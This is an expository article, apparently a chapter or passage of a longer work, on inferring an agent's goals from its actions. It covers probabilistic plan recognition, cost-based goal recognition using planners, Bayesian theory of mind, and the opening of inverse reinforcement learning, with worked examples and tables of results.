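# Weighing explanations of an agent's behaviour: plan recognition, inverse reinforcement learning and theory of mind

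## The problem of inferring aims from actions

Inferring aims from actions means working out what an agent is trying to bring about from a record of what it has done. Suppose a woman packs a bag one morning and goes to the airport. She may be leaving on holiday or flying out for work, or she may be meeting a visitor and have packed the bag for the gym that evening. Each explanation accounts for both actions, and someone who saw nothing else could not rule any of them out. People make such guesses all day, and three fields of research have tried to turn the guessing into a calculation: plan recognition, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI); inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning; and Bayesian theory of mind, from cognitive science.

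Very different states of mind can lead to the same behaviour. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may have gone the wrong way, left something important behind or seen someone she wants to avoid. They hold that many combinations of beliefs and desires typically fit any sequence of behaviour. An observer therefore cannot simply deduce what an agent wants, but can list possible explanations and weigh them.

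### What counts as an explanation

In AI planning, which studies how software can find sequences of actions that lead to a goal, "explanation" is a technical term. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, define an explanation of a set of observations as a set of plans, each of which serves a goal from a known list, where a goal is a condition the agent is trying to bring about. Two explanations of the same actions may differ in their goals, in the plans for reaching them, or in which action belongs to which plan. On the holiday explanation, packing and travelling are steps in a single plan of the woman at the airport, while on the visitor explanation they belong to two unrelated plans. In the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), plans explain the observed actions if they contain them all. An AI system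 may also explain its own plans to its users, but that is a different sense of the word.

*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), distinguishes goal recognition from plan recognition by their output. Goal recognition yields a label, such as "going on holiday", perhaps with a probability attached. Plan recognition yields a structure that can show which tasks the agent has completed and which are still to come. In the holiday example, it might show that the agent has packed a bag and reached the airport but still has to check in and board.

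It also matters whether the agent knows or cares that someone is watching. The woman at the airport presumably does not, which is called keyhole recognition. A smuggler in the same queue would try to keep an observer from inferring the smuggler's aim (adversarial recognition), while a passenger who holds up her boarding pass to a steward wants him to infer hers (intended recognition). An observer who mistakes the smuggler for an ordinary traveller will treat the cover story as evidence of the smuggler's real aim.

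### Abduction

A doctor who sees a fever and a rash and concludes that the child has measles is reasoning to the best explanation. Measles would produce the symptoms, and nothing else the doctor can think of would produce them as readily. Philosophers and computer scientists call this abduction. Unlike deduction, it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, since the child may have some other illness. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, which dates from 1999, credit the AI researcher Eugene Charniak with first arguing, in the 1980s, that plan recognition is a case of abduction.

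It proved hard to define exactly when a plan explains an action. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) considers an observer who knows that people get food by going to a supermarket and who sees someone walk to the A&P on Franklin Street. If a plan explains an action only when the action logically follows from it, the plan to get food doesn't explain this walk, because it implies a trip to some supermarket but doesn't specify which one or whether the person walks or drives. The observer can add assumptions, such as that the person likes to walk and that this shop is the nearest, but needs some limit on them, because strong enough assumptions would "explain" any action.

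A second problem is that several plans often explain the same actions. In another of Kautz's examples, a person gets a gun and goes to a bank. A robbery would explain both events, but so would a hunting trip and a cheque to cash. In 1986, Kautz and James Allen proposed preferring the explanation with the fewest plans, which here is the robbery. Most people would first want to know how common bank robbers are compared with hunters who need cash.

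Probability lets the observer take that into account. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, first construct the plans that could explain the actions and then use probability theory to select the best one. Probability also removes much of the supermarket problem, since a plan only has to make the walk to Franklin Street more or less likely, rather than entail it.

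### Bayes' rule

The rule for weighing hypotheses against evidence is due to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. With *h* for a hypothesis and *o* for what the observer has seen, it reads:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / Σ P(o | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(o | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(h | o) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the observation. The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ on the observer's list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

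Suppose the woman in the airport example leaves on holiday on 2 per cent of days and flies out for work on 3 per cent. She meets visitors at the airport on 5 per cent of days and packs for the gym on 10 per cent, so if these are independent, she does both on 0.5 per cent. All three explanations predict equally well that she will pack a bag and go to the airport. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and the posteriors keep the proportions of the priors: 36 per cent for the holiday, 55 for work and 9 for the visitor and the gym. Seeing her pack and go narrows down the kind of day it is but gives the observer no evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others.

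Then she puts a swimming costume in the bag. Suppose she does that on 60 per cent of holidays, 10 per cent of work trips and 20 per cent of gym days. Multiplying 2, 3 and 0.5 by these likelihoods gives 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum moves the holiday ahead of work, with probabilities of 75 per cent for the holiday, 19 per cent for work and 6 per cent for the gym.

The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. Kautz notes that a Bayesian analysis assumes that its hypotheses are disjoint and exhaustive, so exactly one is true. If the woman is a flight attendant on her way to a shift, an observer who never thought of that has given it a probability of zero, and no later observation will raise it.

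There is some evidence that people weigh goals in roughly this way. Baker and colleagues showed sixteen adults animations of a mouse running through a box with a single inner wall to reach a piece of cheese. They told the viewers beforehand that the mouse had learned a more or less direct path. In one condition it took such paths. In the other it ran first to a particular unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. Every path in both conditions passed through that spot, so "get to the cheese" and "get to the cheese by way of the spot" were logically possible throughout. After each of four runs, the viewers rated which of two new paths the mouse would take next. Those who saw the detours began by expecting the direct path, as the others did, but grew more confident of a detour with every run. A low prior for the odd goal, which repeated evidence overcomes, would produce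 this pattern. However, the sample is small, the instructions largely supplied the viewers' prior, and a gradual shift of opinion doesn't prove that anyone computes the formula.

### Planning problems and decision processes

The likelihoods in the swimming costume example were made up. A serious method has to derive them from an agent model, which is an assumption about how aims and beliefs lead to actions. The usual starting point is to assume that agents act more or less efficiently.

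Efficiency is easiest to define in a planning problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions that lead from one state to another, a cost for each action, a starting state and a goal. For the traveller, a state is where she is and whether her bag is packed, and the cost of an action is the time it takes. Packing takes 10 minutes, a taxi to the airport 30 and the bus 50. Her goal is to be at the airport with a packed bag, so the most efficient plan is to pack and take the taxi, which takes 40 minutes in total. A planning program works from the goal to the actions. Kautz describes plan recognition as the inverse problem, since the recogniser starts from the actions.

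A taxi may get stuck in traffic. A Markov decision process allows for this uncertainty by replacing the fixed outcome of each action with transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the present state and action. ("Markov" means that these chances do not depend on how the agent reached the present state.) It also replaces the single goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to every state or action. The agent tries to maximise the total of these rewards over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. If catching the flight is worth 10 and missing it 0, and the taxi arrives in time nine times out of ten, taking the taxi has an expected reward of 9 before any discount.

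In such a world a fixed list of steps may fail partway through. The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Take the taxi if the roads are clear and the train if they are not" is a policy. So is taking the taxi nine times out of ten on clear mornings and the bus the rest of the time.

### The Boltzmann rule

An observer who assumed perfect efficiency would soon be in trouble. The first time the traveller took the slower bus for no reason, every hypothesis on which the taxi was cheaper would drop to zero. Baker and colleagues instead adopt what they call a soft principle of rationality, which allows for poor planning and unexplained detours. Its usual form is the Boltzmann rule, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, on which the probability of an option falls exponentially with its cost:

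P(a) = exp(−β × c(a)) / Σ exp(−β × c(a′))

Here c(a) is the cost of option *a*, and the sum runs over all the options a′. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favours low-cost options. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the lowest-cost option. Baker and colleagues apply the rule to single actions. In place of cost, they use the expected value of the state that the action leads to, minus the cost of the action, and actions for which this figure is higher are more likely.

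In the taxi and bus example, if cost is counted in units of ten minutes, the taxi costs 3 and the bus 5. With β at 1, the traveller takes the taxi with probability 88 per cent and the bus with probability 12 per cent. With β at 0.1, the split is 55 to 45. The effect of a given β depends on the unit of cost. If cost were counted in minutes, a β of 0.1 would give the 88 to 12 split.

Beta also affects how much the observer learns from an action. Suppose the traveller may also need to hand a key to a friend who lives beside a bus stop on the way. With this errand the bus still costs 5, but the taxi has to make a detour and costs 7. The observer sees her board the bus. If β is 1, as it might be for a careful planner, she would take the bus with probability 88 per cent if she had the errand and 12 per cent if she didn't, so seeing her board raises the odds of the errand more than sevenfold. If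 β is 0.1, as it might be for an erratic planner, the odds rise by only about a fifth, and the bus ride is next to no evidence of the errand.

### Three traditions and one question

Plan recognition is the oldest of the three fields, and it involved psychology from the start. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented a system called BELIEVER as a psychological theory of how people understand the actions of others. Most of the work that Kautz lists from the 1970s and 1980s dealt with a particular setting, such as stories, conversation or computer interfaces, before he and Allen proposed a general formal account. Inverse reinforcement learning appeared around 2000. It assumes that an agent maximises reward and looks for the reward function that would make its behaviour sensible. From about 2005, Baker and colleagues developed a model of how ordinary people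 interpret each other's behaviour. They called it inverse planning, by analogy with the saying that vision is inverse graphics. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) described it as inferring the mental states behind an agent's behaviour by inverting a model of rational planning.

Researchers in these fields have long known about each other's work. In their first paper, Baker and colleagues criticized probabilistic plan recognition for typically storing plans in a form that did not carry over when the surroundings changed. This criticism applies less well to later programs that make new plans for each situation. Baker and colleagues thought inverse reinforcement learning was perhaps the closest to how people reason, though people attribute goals with much more structure than the usual reward function. Some researchers now go further and hold that theory of mind simply is inverse reinforcement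 learning.

Plan recognition, inverse reinforcement learning and Bayesian theory of mind can each start from a list of hypotheses with priors, draw likelihoods from an agent model and apply Bayes' rule. But their hypotheses differ. If a strike has grounded every flight and the woman goes to the airport with her bag anyway, an observer who considers only her goals will find the trip hard to reconcile with a wish to fly, whereas one who also considers her beliefs can conclude that she has not heard about the strike. And if she takes the slow bus to save the fare on a dozen different journeys, an observer can learn something about how she trades time against money, which no single destination captures. Are the three one method under different names, and if not, what does each infer that the others do not?

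## Weighing plans: probabilistic plan recognition

In plan recognition the hypotheses are plans, and most programs in the field take them from a plan library, a fixed list of goals with the recipes for achieving them. Goldman and colleagues made up a small library for a space station whose operators have three goals: more power, more oxygen and a higher temperature. To get more power, an operator can either open panel 1 and start generator B, or open panel 2 and shut down two experiments. To get more oxygen, she can either open panel 1, start generator B and then start the oxygen generator, or reduce consumption by opening panel 3 and sealing off the science module. To raise the temperature, she checks it and then turns up the thermostat. If an observer sees her open panel 1 and start generator B, she may want power, oxygen or both, and she may also intend to raise the temperature but not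 have started.

### The fewest plans

Kautz and Allen (1986) prefer the explanation with the fewest plans, which leaves two candidates here, one plan for power or one plan for oxygen. The observer need not choose between them and may conclude whatever the smallest explanations have in common, which is little more than that the operator wanted generator B running. Kautz named this kind of inference "minimum covering entailment" in his thesis, *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*. If the operator now checks the temperature, no single plan covers all three actions, and the observer has to assume two plans.

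Plan recognition is difficult without some limit of this kind. Other programs reversed the link between plans and actions. For example, since a plan to cash a cheque includes a trip to the bank, a trip to the bank may be part of such a plan. Kautz objected that these rules generate "staggering numbers of possible plans". He also discussed a program that gave every assumption a numerical penalty and searched for the explanation with the lowest total penalty, but nobody had yet worked out how to generate the penalties automatically or found a theoretical basis for combining them.

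Charniak and Goldman used probability instead. Their model uses stored facts about the world to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents a possible event and each link shows that one event affects the probability of another. Goldman and colleagues summarise the case against counting plans by noting that two explanations can contain the same number of plans and still differ in probability. If the station needs extra power twice a day and extra oxygen once a month, an observer who sees generator B start should consider power the more likely reason, although each explanation contains one plan.

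Probabilistic plan recognition retains the older rule's sound preference for explanations with fewer goals, unless the evidence strongly favours a longer one. If each goal has an independent prior of 1 in 100, an explanation with one goal starts from 1 in 100 and an explanation with two starts from 1 in 10,000. Probability also gives a principled way to set the costs that Kautz found inadequate. Since probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, so the negative logarithm of a goal's prior can serve as the cost of assuming it, with rarer goals having higher costs.

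### Adding up the explanations

The observer cannot judge from priors alone how strongly a sequence of actions supports a plan. That takes an agent model, and Goldman and colleagues proposed a simple one. The agent decides at the outset which goals to pursue and picks a recipe for each. Her pending actions at any moment are those for which she has completed all the earlier steps required. She picks one at random, carries it out, and picks again from the updated list. An operator who wants both power from generator B and a higher temperature starts with two pending actions, opening panel 1 and checking the temperature. Once she has opened the panel, starting the generator replaces that action on the list.

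Real operators do not choose their next action at random, but the model works well for people who do several things at once. Geib and colleagues give the example of someone who looks after a small child, does the laundry and cleans the kitchen at the same time. Some researchers had treated plan recognition as parsing, the analysis of a sentence by the rules of a grammar, with actions in place of words. But standard parsing programs rely on the fact that speakers don't interleave sentences.

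PHATT, which Geib and Goldman described in 2003, and its successor Yappr (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer) implement the model as algorithms. Both list every explanation that the plan library allows. They take the observed actions in order and try to fit each one into every explanation built so far. An action may be the next step of a plan already under way, open a subtask within such a plan, or start a new plan. If the action fits an explanation in several places, the program makes a copy of the explanation for each, and if it fits nowhere, the program discards the explanation.

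Each surviving explanation *e* gets a weight, which is the probability that *e* is true and that the observed actions, obs, occur. In the notation of Geib and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is:

P(e ∧ obs) = Π P(Gᵢ) × Π [P(ruleⱼ) × 1/nⱼ]

The first product multiplies the priors of all the goals in the explanation. The second is taken over the observed actions. For each action, P(ruleⱼ) is the probability of the recipe choices that the action reveals, and nⱼ is the number of ways the agent could have continued at that point. If a goal has two recipes, the program gives each a probability of 1/2, and if three continuations are open, it gives each 1/3. Geib and colleagues chose these even splits for simplicity and note that a richer model of the agent's decisions could replace them.

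The probability of a goal *g* is then the total weight of the explanations that contain it, divided by the total weight of all explanations:

P(g | obs) = Σ P(e ∧ obs) over every e that contains g / Σ P(e ∧ obs) over every e

A goal can therefore be very probable even though each explanation that contains it is improbable. The goals' probabilities can also add up to more than one, because an agent can pursue several goals at once.

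*On plan recognition and parsing*, by Maraist, Geib and Goldman, notes that a later action can change the number of continuations counted at earlier points. The model assumes that the agent settles on all her goals before she acts. If she first checks the temperature on her third move, then on any explanation that includes the temperature goal, she could have checked it on her first or second. The program has to go back and raise the counts for those moves, which lowers the weight of the explanation.

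### An example by hand

A library with only two goals is enough to show how the probabilities change. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, goal *p* requires the actions *a*, *b* and *c* in that order, and goal *q* requires *a* and then *d*. We can read *a* as boiling water, *b* as cooking pasta, *c* as draining it, and *d* as making tea. One pan of water can serve both goals. The agent adopts each goal with probability 1/2, independently of the other, so before she acts there are four equally likely combinations of goals.

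| Goals adopted | Prior | After *a* | Chance that *b* comes next | After *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Pasta only (*p*) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Tea only (*q*) | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When she boils water, she rules out the case with neither goal. In each of the other three cases, boiling water was the only pending action and so had probability 1. Each of these cases therefore now has probability 1/3. Pasta is a goal in two of the three, and so is tea, so each goal has probability 2/3.

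Then she puts in the pasta. If she wants only pasta, this was her only possible next action. If she wants both, she could have made the tea first, so the chance of this action was 1/2. Multiplying gives weights of 1/3 for pasta alone and 1/6 for both, and dividing by their sum gives 2/3 and 1/3. It is now certain that she wants pasta, and the probability that she wants tea has fallen from 2/3 to 1/3. The probability that she drains the pasta next is 5/6.

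Everything she did was compatible with wanting tea. Goldman and colleagues describe the fall in tea's probability as explaining away. The boiling water was evidence for tea only while it was unexplained, and the pasta now explains it. But explaining away accounts for only part of the fall, since it would bring tea back to its prior of 1/2. The further drop to 1/3 comes from her turning to the pasta when, if she had also wanted tea, she might have made it instead.

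Yappr would give different figures here because it assigns every observed action to a single plan and includes only goals the agent has already started pursuing. It would split the probability evenly between pasta and tea after the water boils, then rule out tea once the pasta goes in. Goldman and colleagues' model is the better choice when one action can serve two goals.

Now suppose that the observer is a kitchen robot and puts in the pasta itself. The person has still only boiled water, so the probabilities of pasta and tea both stay at 2/3. But the forecast of her next action changes, because she can now drain the pasta. The chance that she does this next is 1/2, the same as the chance that she would have put the pasta in herself. If the program counted the robot's action as hers, it would raise the probability of pasta to 1 merely because the robot had acted on a guess. To prevent this,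 Goldman and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of interventions, which disconnects an event the observer brings about from its usual causes but keeps its effects. They wanted to build software that helps operators of industrial plants through a crisis, where the program and the person act in turn.

### Actions that fail to appear

On the space station, the observer has seen the operator open panel 1 and start generator B. With a prior of 0.5 for each goal and an even chance for each recipe, Goldman and colleagues give the power and oxygen goals a probability of 0.64 each. When the operator then checks the temperature, power rises to 0.74 and oxygen falls to 0.48. When she turns up the thermostat, power rises to 0.83 and oxygen falls to 0.31.

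Both of her later actions concern the temperature, and the evidence against oxygen is that she has not started the oxygen generator. If she wants power and a higher temperature, then once the generator is running, the only action left is to check the temperature, and the only one after that is to turn up the thermostat, so each action had a probability of 1. If she wants oxygen and a higher temperature, she could instead have started the oxygen generator both times, so each of her choices had a probability of 1/2. The two explanations were equally probable when the generator started, so after her two later actions the first is four times as probable as the second.

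According to Goldman and colleagues, earlier systems could not draw this inference because they did not treat the observations as a sequence in time. They could leave open whether an action had occurred, or assert that it had not occurred and never would, but they could not represent that it had not occurred yet.

The weight given to a missing action depends on the assumption that the agent chooses at random among pending actions. An operator who routinely finishes every other job before touching the oxygen supply would produce exactly the same record, and the program would be wrong about her for as long as she kept to that routine. The inference also assumes that the observer would have noticed the oxygen generator starting. Goldman and colleagues suggest improving the model by making an action more likely the longer it has been pending. A long absence would then be stronger evidence, but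 the error about the methodical operator would be worse.

Two further refinements matter for a program that is supposed to help. The first is to allow for actions that serve no further purpose, as when an idle operator glances at the thermometer. Under a model that leaves this out, a single glance proves that she wants to raise the temperature, and an assistant might turn up the heating. If idle glances are common and the model allows for them, the glance is much weaker evidence of that goal. The second refinement is to let the priors depend on circumstances. Suppose the operators adopt the power goal exactly when they are preparing for a spacewalk. An observer who knows that they are preparing for one can be certain of the goal before anyone has acted, and the probability that the first action will be to open panel 2 rises from 0.15 to 0.29.

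### The cost of listing every explanation

In the worst case, the number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of observed actions. To measure the practical effect, Geib and colleagues generated plan libraries with 100 goals and nine actions per plan. They gave both programs the complete, error-free record of one plan at a time. They varied how much the library constrained the order of the steps, using 100 records for each condition.

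| Order of steps within each recipe | PHATT, mean time | Yappr, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 41 ms | 7 ms |
| Only the first step fixed | 19 ms | 7 ms |
| Only the last step fixed | 193 ms | 20 ms |
| No fixed order | did not finish | 15,728 ms |

When the steps could come in any order, PHATT failed to finish even when it had several minutes. If any step of a recipe can come first, almost every observed action could be the start of another plan, and the program has to keep track of all these possibilities until later actions rule them out. Requiring a specific first step rules out most of them immediately.

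Yappr considers as many explanations as PHATT but is faster because it copies less. PHATT stores the whole tree of goals, subtasks and actions for every plan in an explanation, and duplicates it whenever an action fits in two places. Yappr keeps only the parts of each plan that the agent has yet to carry out, with a short record of the rules used so far. This is enough to calculate the probability of each goal. But Yappr must rebuild the trees to identify which recipe the agent is following, and Geib and colleagues concede that it might then lose its speed advantage over PHATT.

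The times come from a computer of the early 2000s. They would be much shorter now, but they would still grow exponentially. Nine actions toward one goal is also a very short record. An hour in the kitchen with the child and the laundry would produce far more actions.

Someone also has to write the plan library, and may leave plans out. Geib and colleagues partly protect Yappr against such omissions by allowing every action to count as a goal. An action that belongs to no known plan then adds a goal to the explanation and lowers the explanation's weight. Without this allowance, the program would have no explanation at all. The program can keep running, but it cannot identify the unknown plan.

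### A planning program in place of the library

In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner replaced the plan library with a description of the available actions, including their effects and costs. The observer still needs a list of possible goals, but a planning program works out the plans when needed.

They had tried a simpler version the year before. In that version, a goal accounts for the observed actions if at least one of the cheapest plans for it contains them in the right order. The trouble is that a single wasted step may rule out every goal on the list. The 2010 method softens the test by having the planning program find two costs for each goal *G*. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions *O* in order. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. Their difference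 is:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann rule, with "a plan that contains the observed actions" and "a plan that does not" as the only two options. Since their probabilities must add up to one, the rule becomes:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

In the earlier choice between taxi and bus, Δ for the taxi is 3 − 5 = −2, and with β at 1 the likelihood is again 88 per cent. If the observed actions don't change the cost of reaching goal *G*, Δ is zero and the likelihood is 50 per cent. If they raise that cost a lot, as a long detour would, the likelihood is close to zero. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood under each goal with that goal's prior.

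An ordinary planning program doesn't take observed actions as input, so Ramírez and Geffner encode them in the planning problem and leave the program unchanged. Each observed action gives the agent an invisible tick, but only if she already has the tick for the observed action before it. A plan that leaves her with the last tick therefore contains all the observed actions in order. The program finds the first cost by planning to reach the goal with the last tick, and the second by planning to reach it without the last tick.

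They explain with an example why the second cost matters. An agent on a grid, who can move only horizontally or vertically, takes a first step straight up. Of three possible goals, one lies directly above her and the others lie above her to the left and right. The step fits a shortest path to all three. But an agent bound for the middle goal has to start by going up to avoid a detour, while one bound for the left or right goal could also have started sideways. In a version of this example where avoiding the observed route adds 2 to the cost of reaching the middle goal and nothing to the cost of reaching the others, with β = 1 and equal priors, the middle goal has a probability of 47 per cent and each of the others a little under 27.

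In the Noisy Walk, their main illustration, an agent starts at the bottom of an 11 × 11 grid with six possible goals, A to F. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move √2. She ends up at E by a route that is not a shortest path to any of the six, so the 2009 method would have rejected them all. After her sixth step, the cheapest route to A that includes her moves so far costs 7 + 3√2, about 11.2, and the cheapest that does not costs 1 + 5√2, about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for A, but only 2(√2 − 1), about 0.8, for C. If β is 1, her moves have a likelihood of 4 per cent given goal A and 30 per cent given goal C, so with equal priors C is between seven and eight times as probable. The most probable goals are A, B and C in the first three steps, C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh.

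Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including one in which an agent arranges lettered blocks into one of twenty words and another in which a hacker tries to break into servers, vandalise them or steal information. They generated a plan for a hidden goal, revealed a percentage of the plan's actions and checked whether the hidden goal was among those the method ranked highest. They also compared planning programs. One always found an optimal plan, and another, the greedy one, stopped at the first plan it found. The times in the table are for a complete problem with half of the actions revealed.

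| Problem | Goals | Hidden goal ranked top, 10% of actions seen (exact / greedy) | Hidden goal ranked top, 50% seen (exact / greedy) | Mean time in seconds (exact / greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered blocks | 20 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 54% | 1,423 / 53 |
| Keys on a grid | 7.5 on average | 75% / 75% | 100% / 100% | 203 / 9 |
| Network intrusion | 15 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 104 / 4 |
| Parcel delivery | 10 | 90% / 60% | 100% / 100% | 813 / 5 |
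| Student on a campus | 2 | 93% / 67% | 100% / 80% | 1.1 / 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 88% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 219 / 0.7 |

The perfect score for the lettered blocks is less impressive than it looks, because an average of six words tied for first place when a tenth of the actions were observed, and about two when half were. The greedy program's failure on the same problem shows how much the method depends on accurate costs. The likelihood depends on a small difference between two costs, and an error in either can be larger than that difference. A third program, which kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds, nearly matched the exact one on every problem.

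These tests favour the method because every agent pursued one of the listed goals and none acted to mislead. The hidden plans were optimal or, in two of the six domains, suboptimal. The success rates show that the inference works when the agent model is roughly right.

When an agent pursues two goals at once, a library-based program has to combine two recipes, and Ramírez and Geffner point out that it is not always clear when the combination is a valid plan. A planning program looks for a single plan that achieves both goals. It also allows gaps in the record, unlike the similar inverse planning model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed independently. However, the observer has to assume that the outcome of every action is certain and that both parties know the starting state. The formula also considers only the optimal plan on each side, whereas a strict application of Bayes' rule would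 add up all the plans.

### Whether the route matters

The method runs the planning program twice for every goal, and an observer who follows someone in real time has to repeat both runs after each new observation. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) looked for a shortcut for cases where the agent is travelling and each goal is a destination. They imagine an airport surveillance system that has to work out which gate a passenger is heading for while she buys a newspaper, fetches a coffee and looks for the toilets. They found that the system needs to know only where she came in and where she is now to rank the gates.

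The first of the argument's two steps replaces the lowest cost of any route that misses at least one of the observed places with the lowest cost of any route at all. This changes the value only if every lowest-cost route to a gate passes through all the observed places, because otherwise one of those routes already misses one. The difference for a gate is then the lowest cost of reaching it from the entrance through all the places where the system has seen her, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the entrance by any route.

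The second step takes the route through the observed places and splits it at her present position. The part from the entrance to her position has the same cost whichever gate she is heading for, so it cancels when the system compares two gates. Each gate is then scored by the cost from her position to the gate minus the cost from the entrance to the gate, and the gate with the lowest score is the most probable.

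The proof covers the ranking of the gates but not their exact probabilities. Suppose the passenger is on a shortest route to gate 1, and reaching gate 2 through this spot takes 2 units more than going there directly. If she came straight to this spot, the differences are 0 and 2, and with β at 1 and equal priors gate 1 has a probability of 81 per cent. If she first wandered about for 10 units, the differences are 10 and 12, and the probability rises to 88 per cent. Gate 1 ranks first in both cases, but the rise is a quirk of the formula, since her wandering gives the observer no good reason to be more confident of her gate.

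Masters and Sardina use the result to work out how close to a destination an agent must be before that destination is sure to be the most probable. Take two destinations, L and R, at distances of 11 and 8 from the entrance and 9 from each other. The radius is (9 + 11 − 8)/2, or 6, for L and (9 + 8 − 11)/2, or 3, for R. If the priors are equal, guards who care only about L can wait at a distance of 6 from it without following anyone. The shortcut is also much faster. On maps of connected rooms, it took about three seconds to pick out the same most probable destination as the original formula, which took from about one minute to more than the three-minute time limit.

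The shortcut and Ramírez and Geffner's original formula can rank goals differently in one situation, which is common on railways. Suppose a passenger boards at Edgware Road on the London Underground's Circle Line, and someone sees her at Great Portland Street. She may be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, which come in that order further along. The shortcut ranks the three equally, since she is on the best route to each. The original formula puts King's Cross first, because it would have been the longest journey of the three if she had gone round the other way. Masters and Sardina doubt that this ranking is sensible. It follows from Bayes' rule, but the effect should be small, because a likelihood cannot exceed one, and if the other way round is much longer for all three stations, all three likelihoods are already close to one.

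Masters and Sardina give reasons why the ranking can reasonably ignore the route. The system knows where the passenger started, and on a map her present position is the only thing about her that affects the cost of going on. The cost of her route so far is the same whichever gate she is heading for. The result fails when something besides position matters. In one of their examples, an observer sees someone load a gun and later arrive at an airport. An observer who considers only the arrival cannot tell an assassin from a holidaymaker. The full cost comparison takes the gun into account and can tell them apart, since loading it is a wasted step for a person going on holiday.

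Even on a map, though, the route can carry information. Masters and Sardina admit that a gate should perhaps get a higher probability if a passenger walks straight to it than if the passenger zigzags past several others first, and that neither their formula nor the original can distinguish the two cases. They also describe a traveller from Melbourne who may be going to Sydney or Adelaide and turns up at Lakes Entrance, on the coast east of Melbourne. A cost-based program and a program with a library of routes would both infer that the destination is Sydney. The cost-based program would then predict that the traveller will turn inland, towards the fastest road. The program with a library would match the path to the scenic route and predict that the next stop is Eden, further along the coast, which is much more plausible.

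The traveller's detour reveals something about what the traveller wants, but the observer's hypotheses cover only destinations, so they can't represent a preference for one route over another. A similar case is the mouse in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, which ran to its cheese by way of an unmarked spot. The observer is right to ignore the route if the traveller wants only to arrive and any detours are mistakes unrelated to the destination. But if the traveller prefers the coast, the observer needs hypotheses about how much the traveller values each stretch of road.

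## Inferring rewards: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces the list of goals with a space of possible reward functions, so it can represent a traveller who finds the view from the coast road worth the extra hours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given a record of what it did in a variety of circumstances, a record of what it could sense, and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the first algorithms for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to help machines acquire skills by watching experts, and to help scientists find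 out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Suppose a student spends every hour in either a library or a café. At the end of each hour she can stay or move, with no penalty for moving. She always leaves the library for the café, and once there she stays. If this is the best she can do, what must the two places be worth to her?

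Let an hour in the café be worth *c* and an hour in the library *l*, and let the discount factor be 0.9. Staying in the café forever is worth *c* + 0.9*c* + 0.81*c* and so on, which adds up to 10*c*. An hour in the library followed by the café forever is worth *l* + 9*c*. Her policy is optimal if 10*c* is at least *l* + 9*c*, which means *c* is at least *l*.

Ng and Russell's condition extends this comparison to any finite number of states. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and V the list of values, where the value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there under the observed policy. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under that policy. Then V = R + γPV, which gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. If Pₐ is the corresponding table for some other action *a*, the observed policy is optimal exactly when, in every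 state and for every *a*:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In words, the agent never gains by taking a different action once and then returning to the observed policy. Checking single departures is enough, because if a series of them could improve on the policy, at least one would do so by itself.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it makes every policy optimal, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Countless other reward functions also meet it. In the student's case, the observer can rule out only reward functions that value the library above the café.

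Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the solutions. It looks for the rewards that maximise

Σ minₐ [(P − Pₐ)V] − λ Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over the states and no reward may exceed a fixed maximum size. The first term is the margin by which the observed action beats the next best one. The second is a penalty, with a strength λ that the observer sets, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. Without the cap on rewards, the margin could grow for ever simply by multiplying them all. A standard technique called linear programming solves the problem efficiently.

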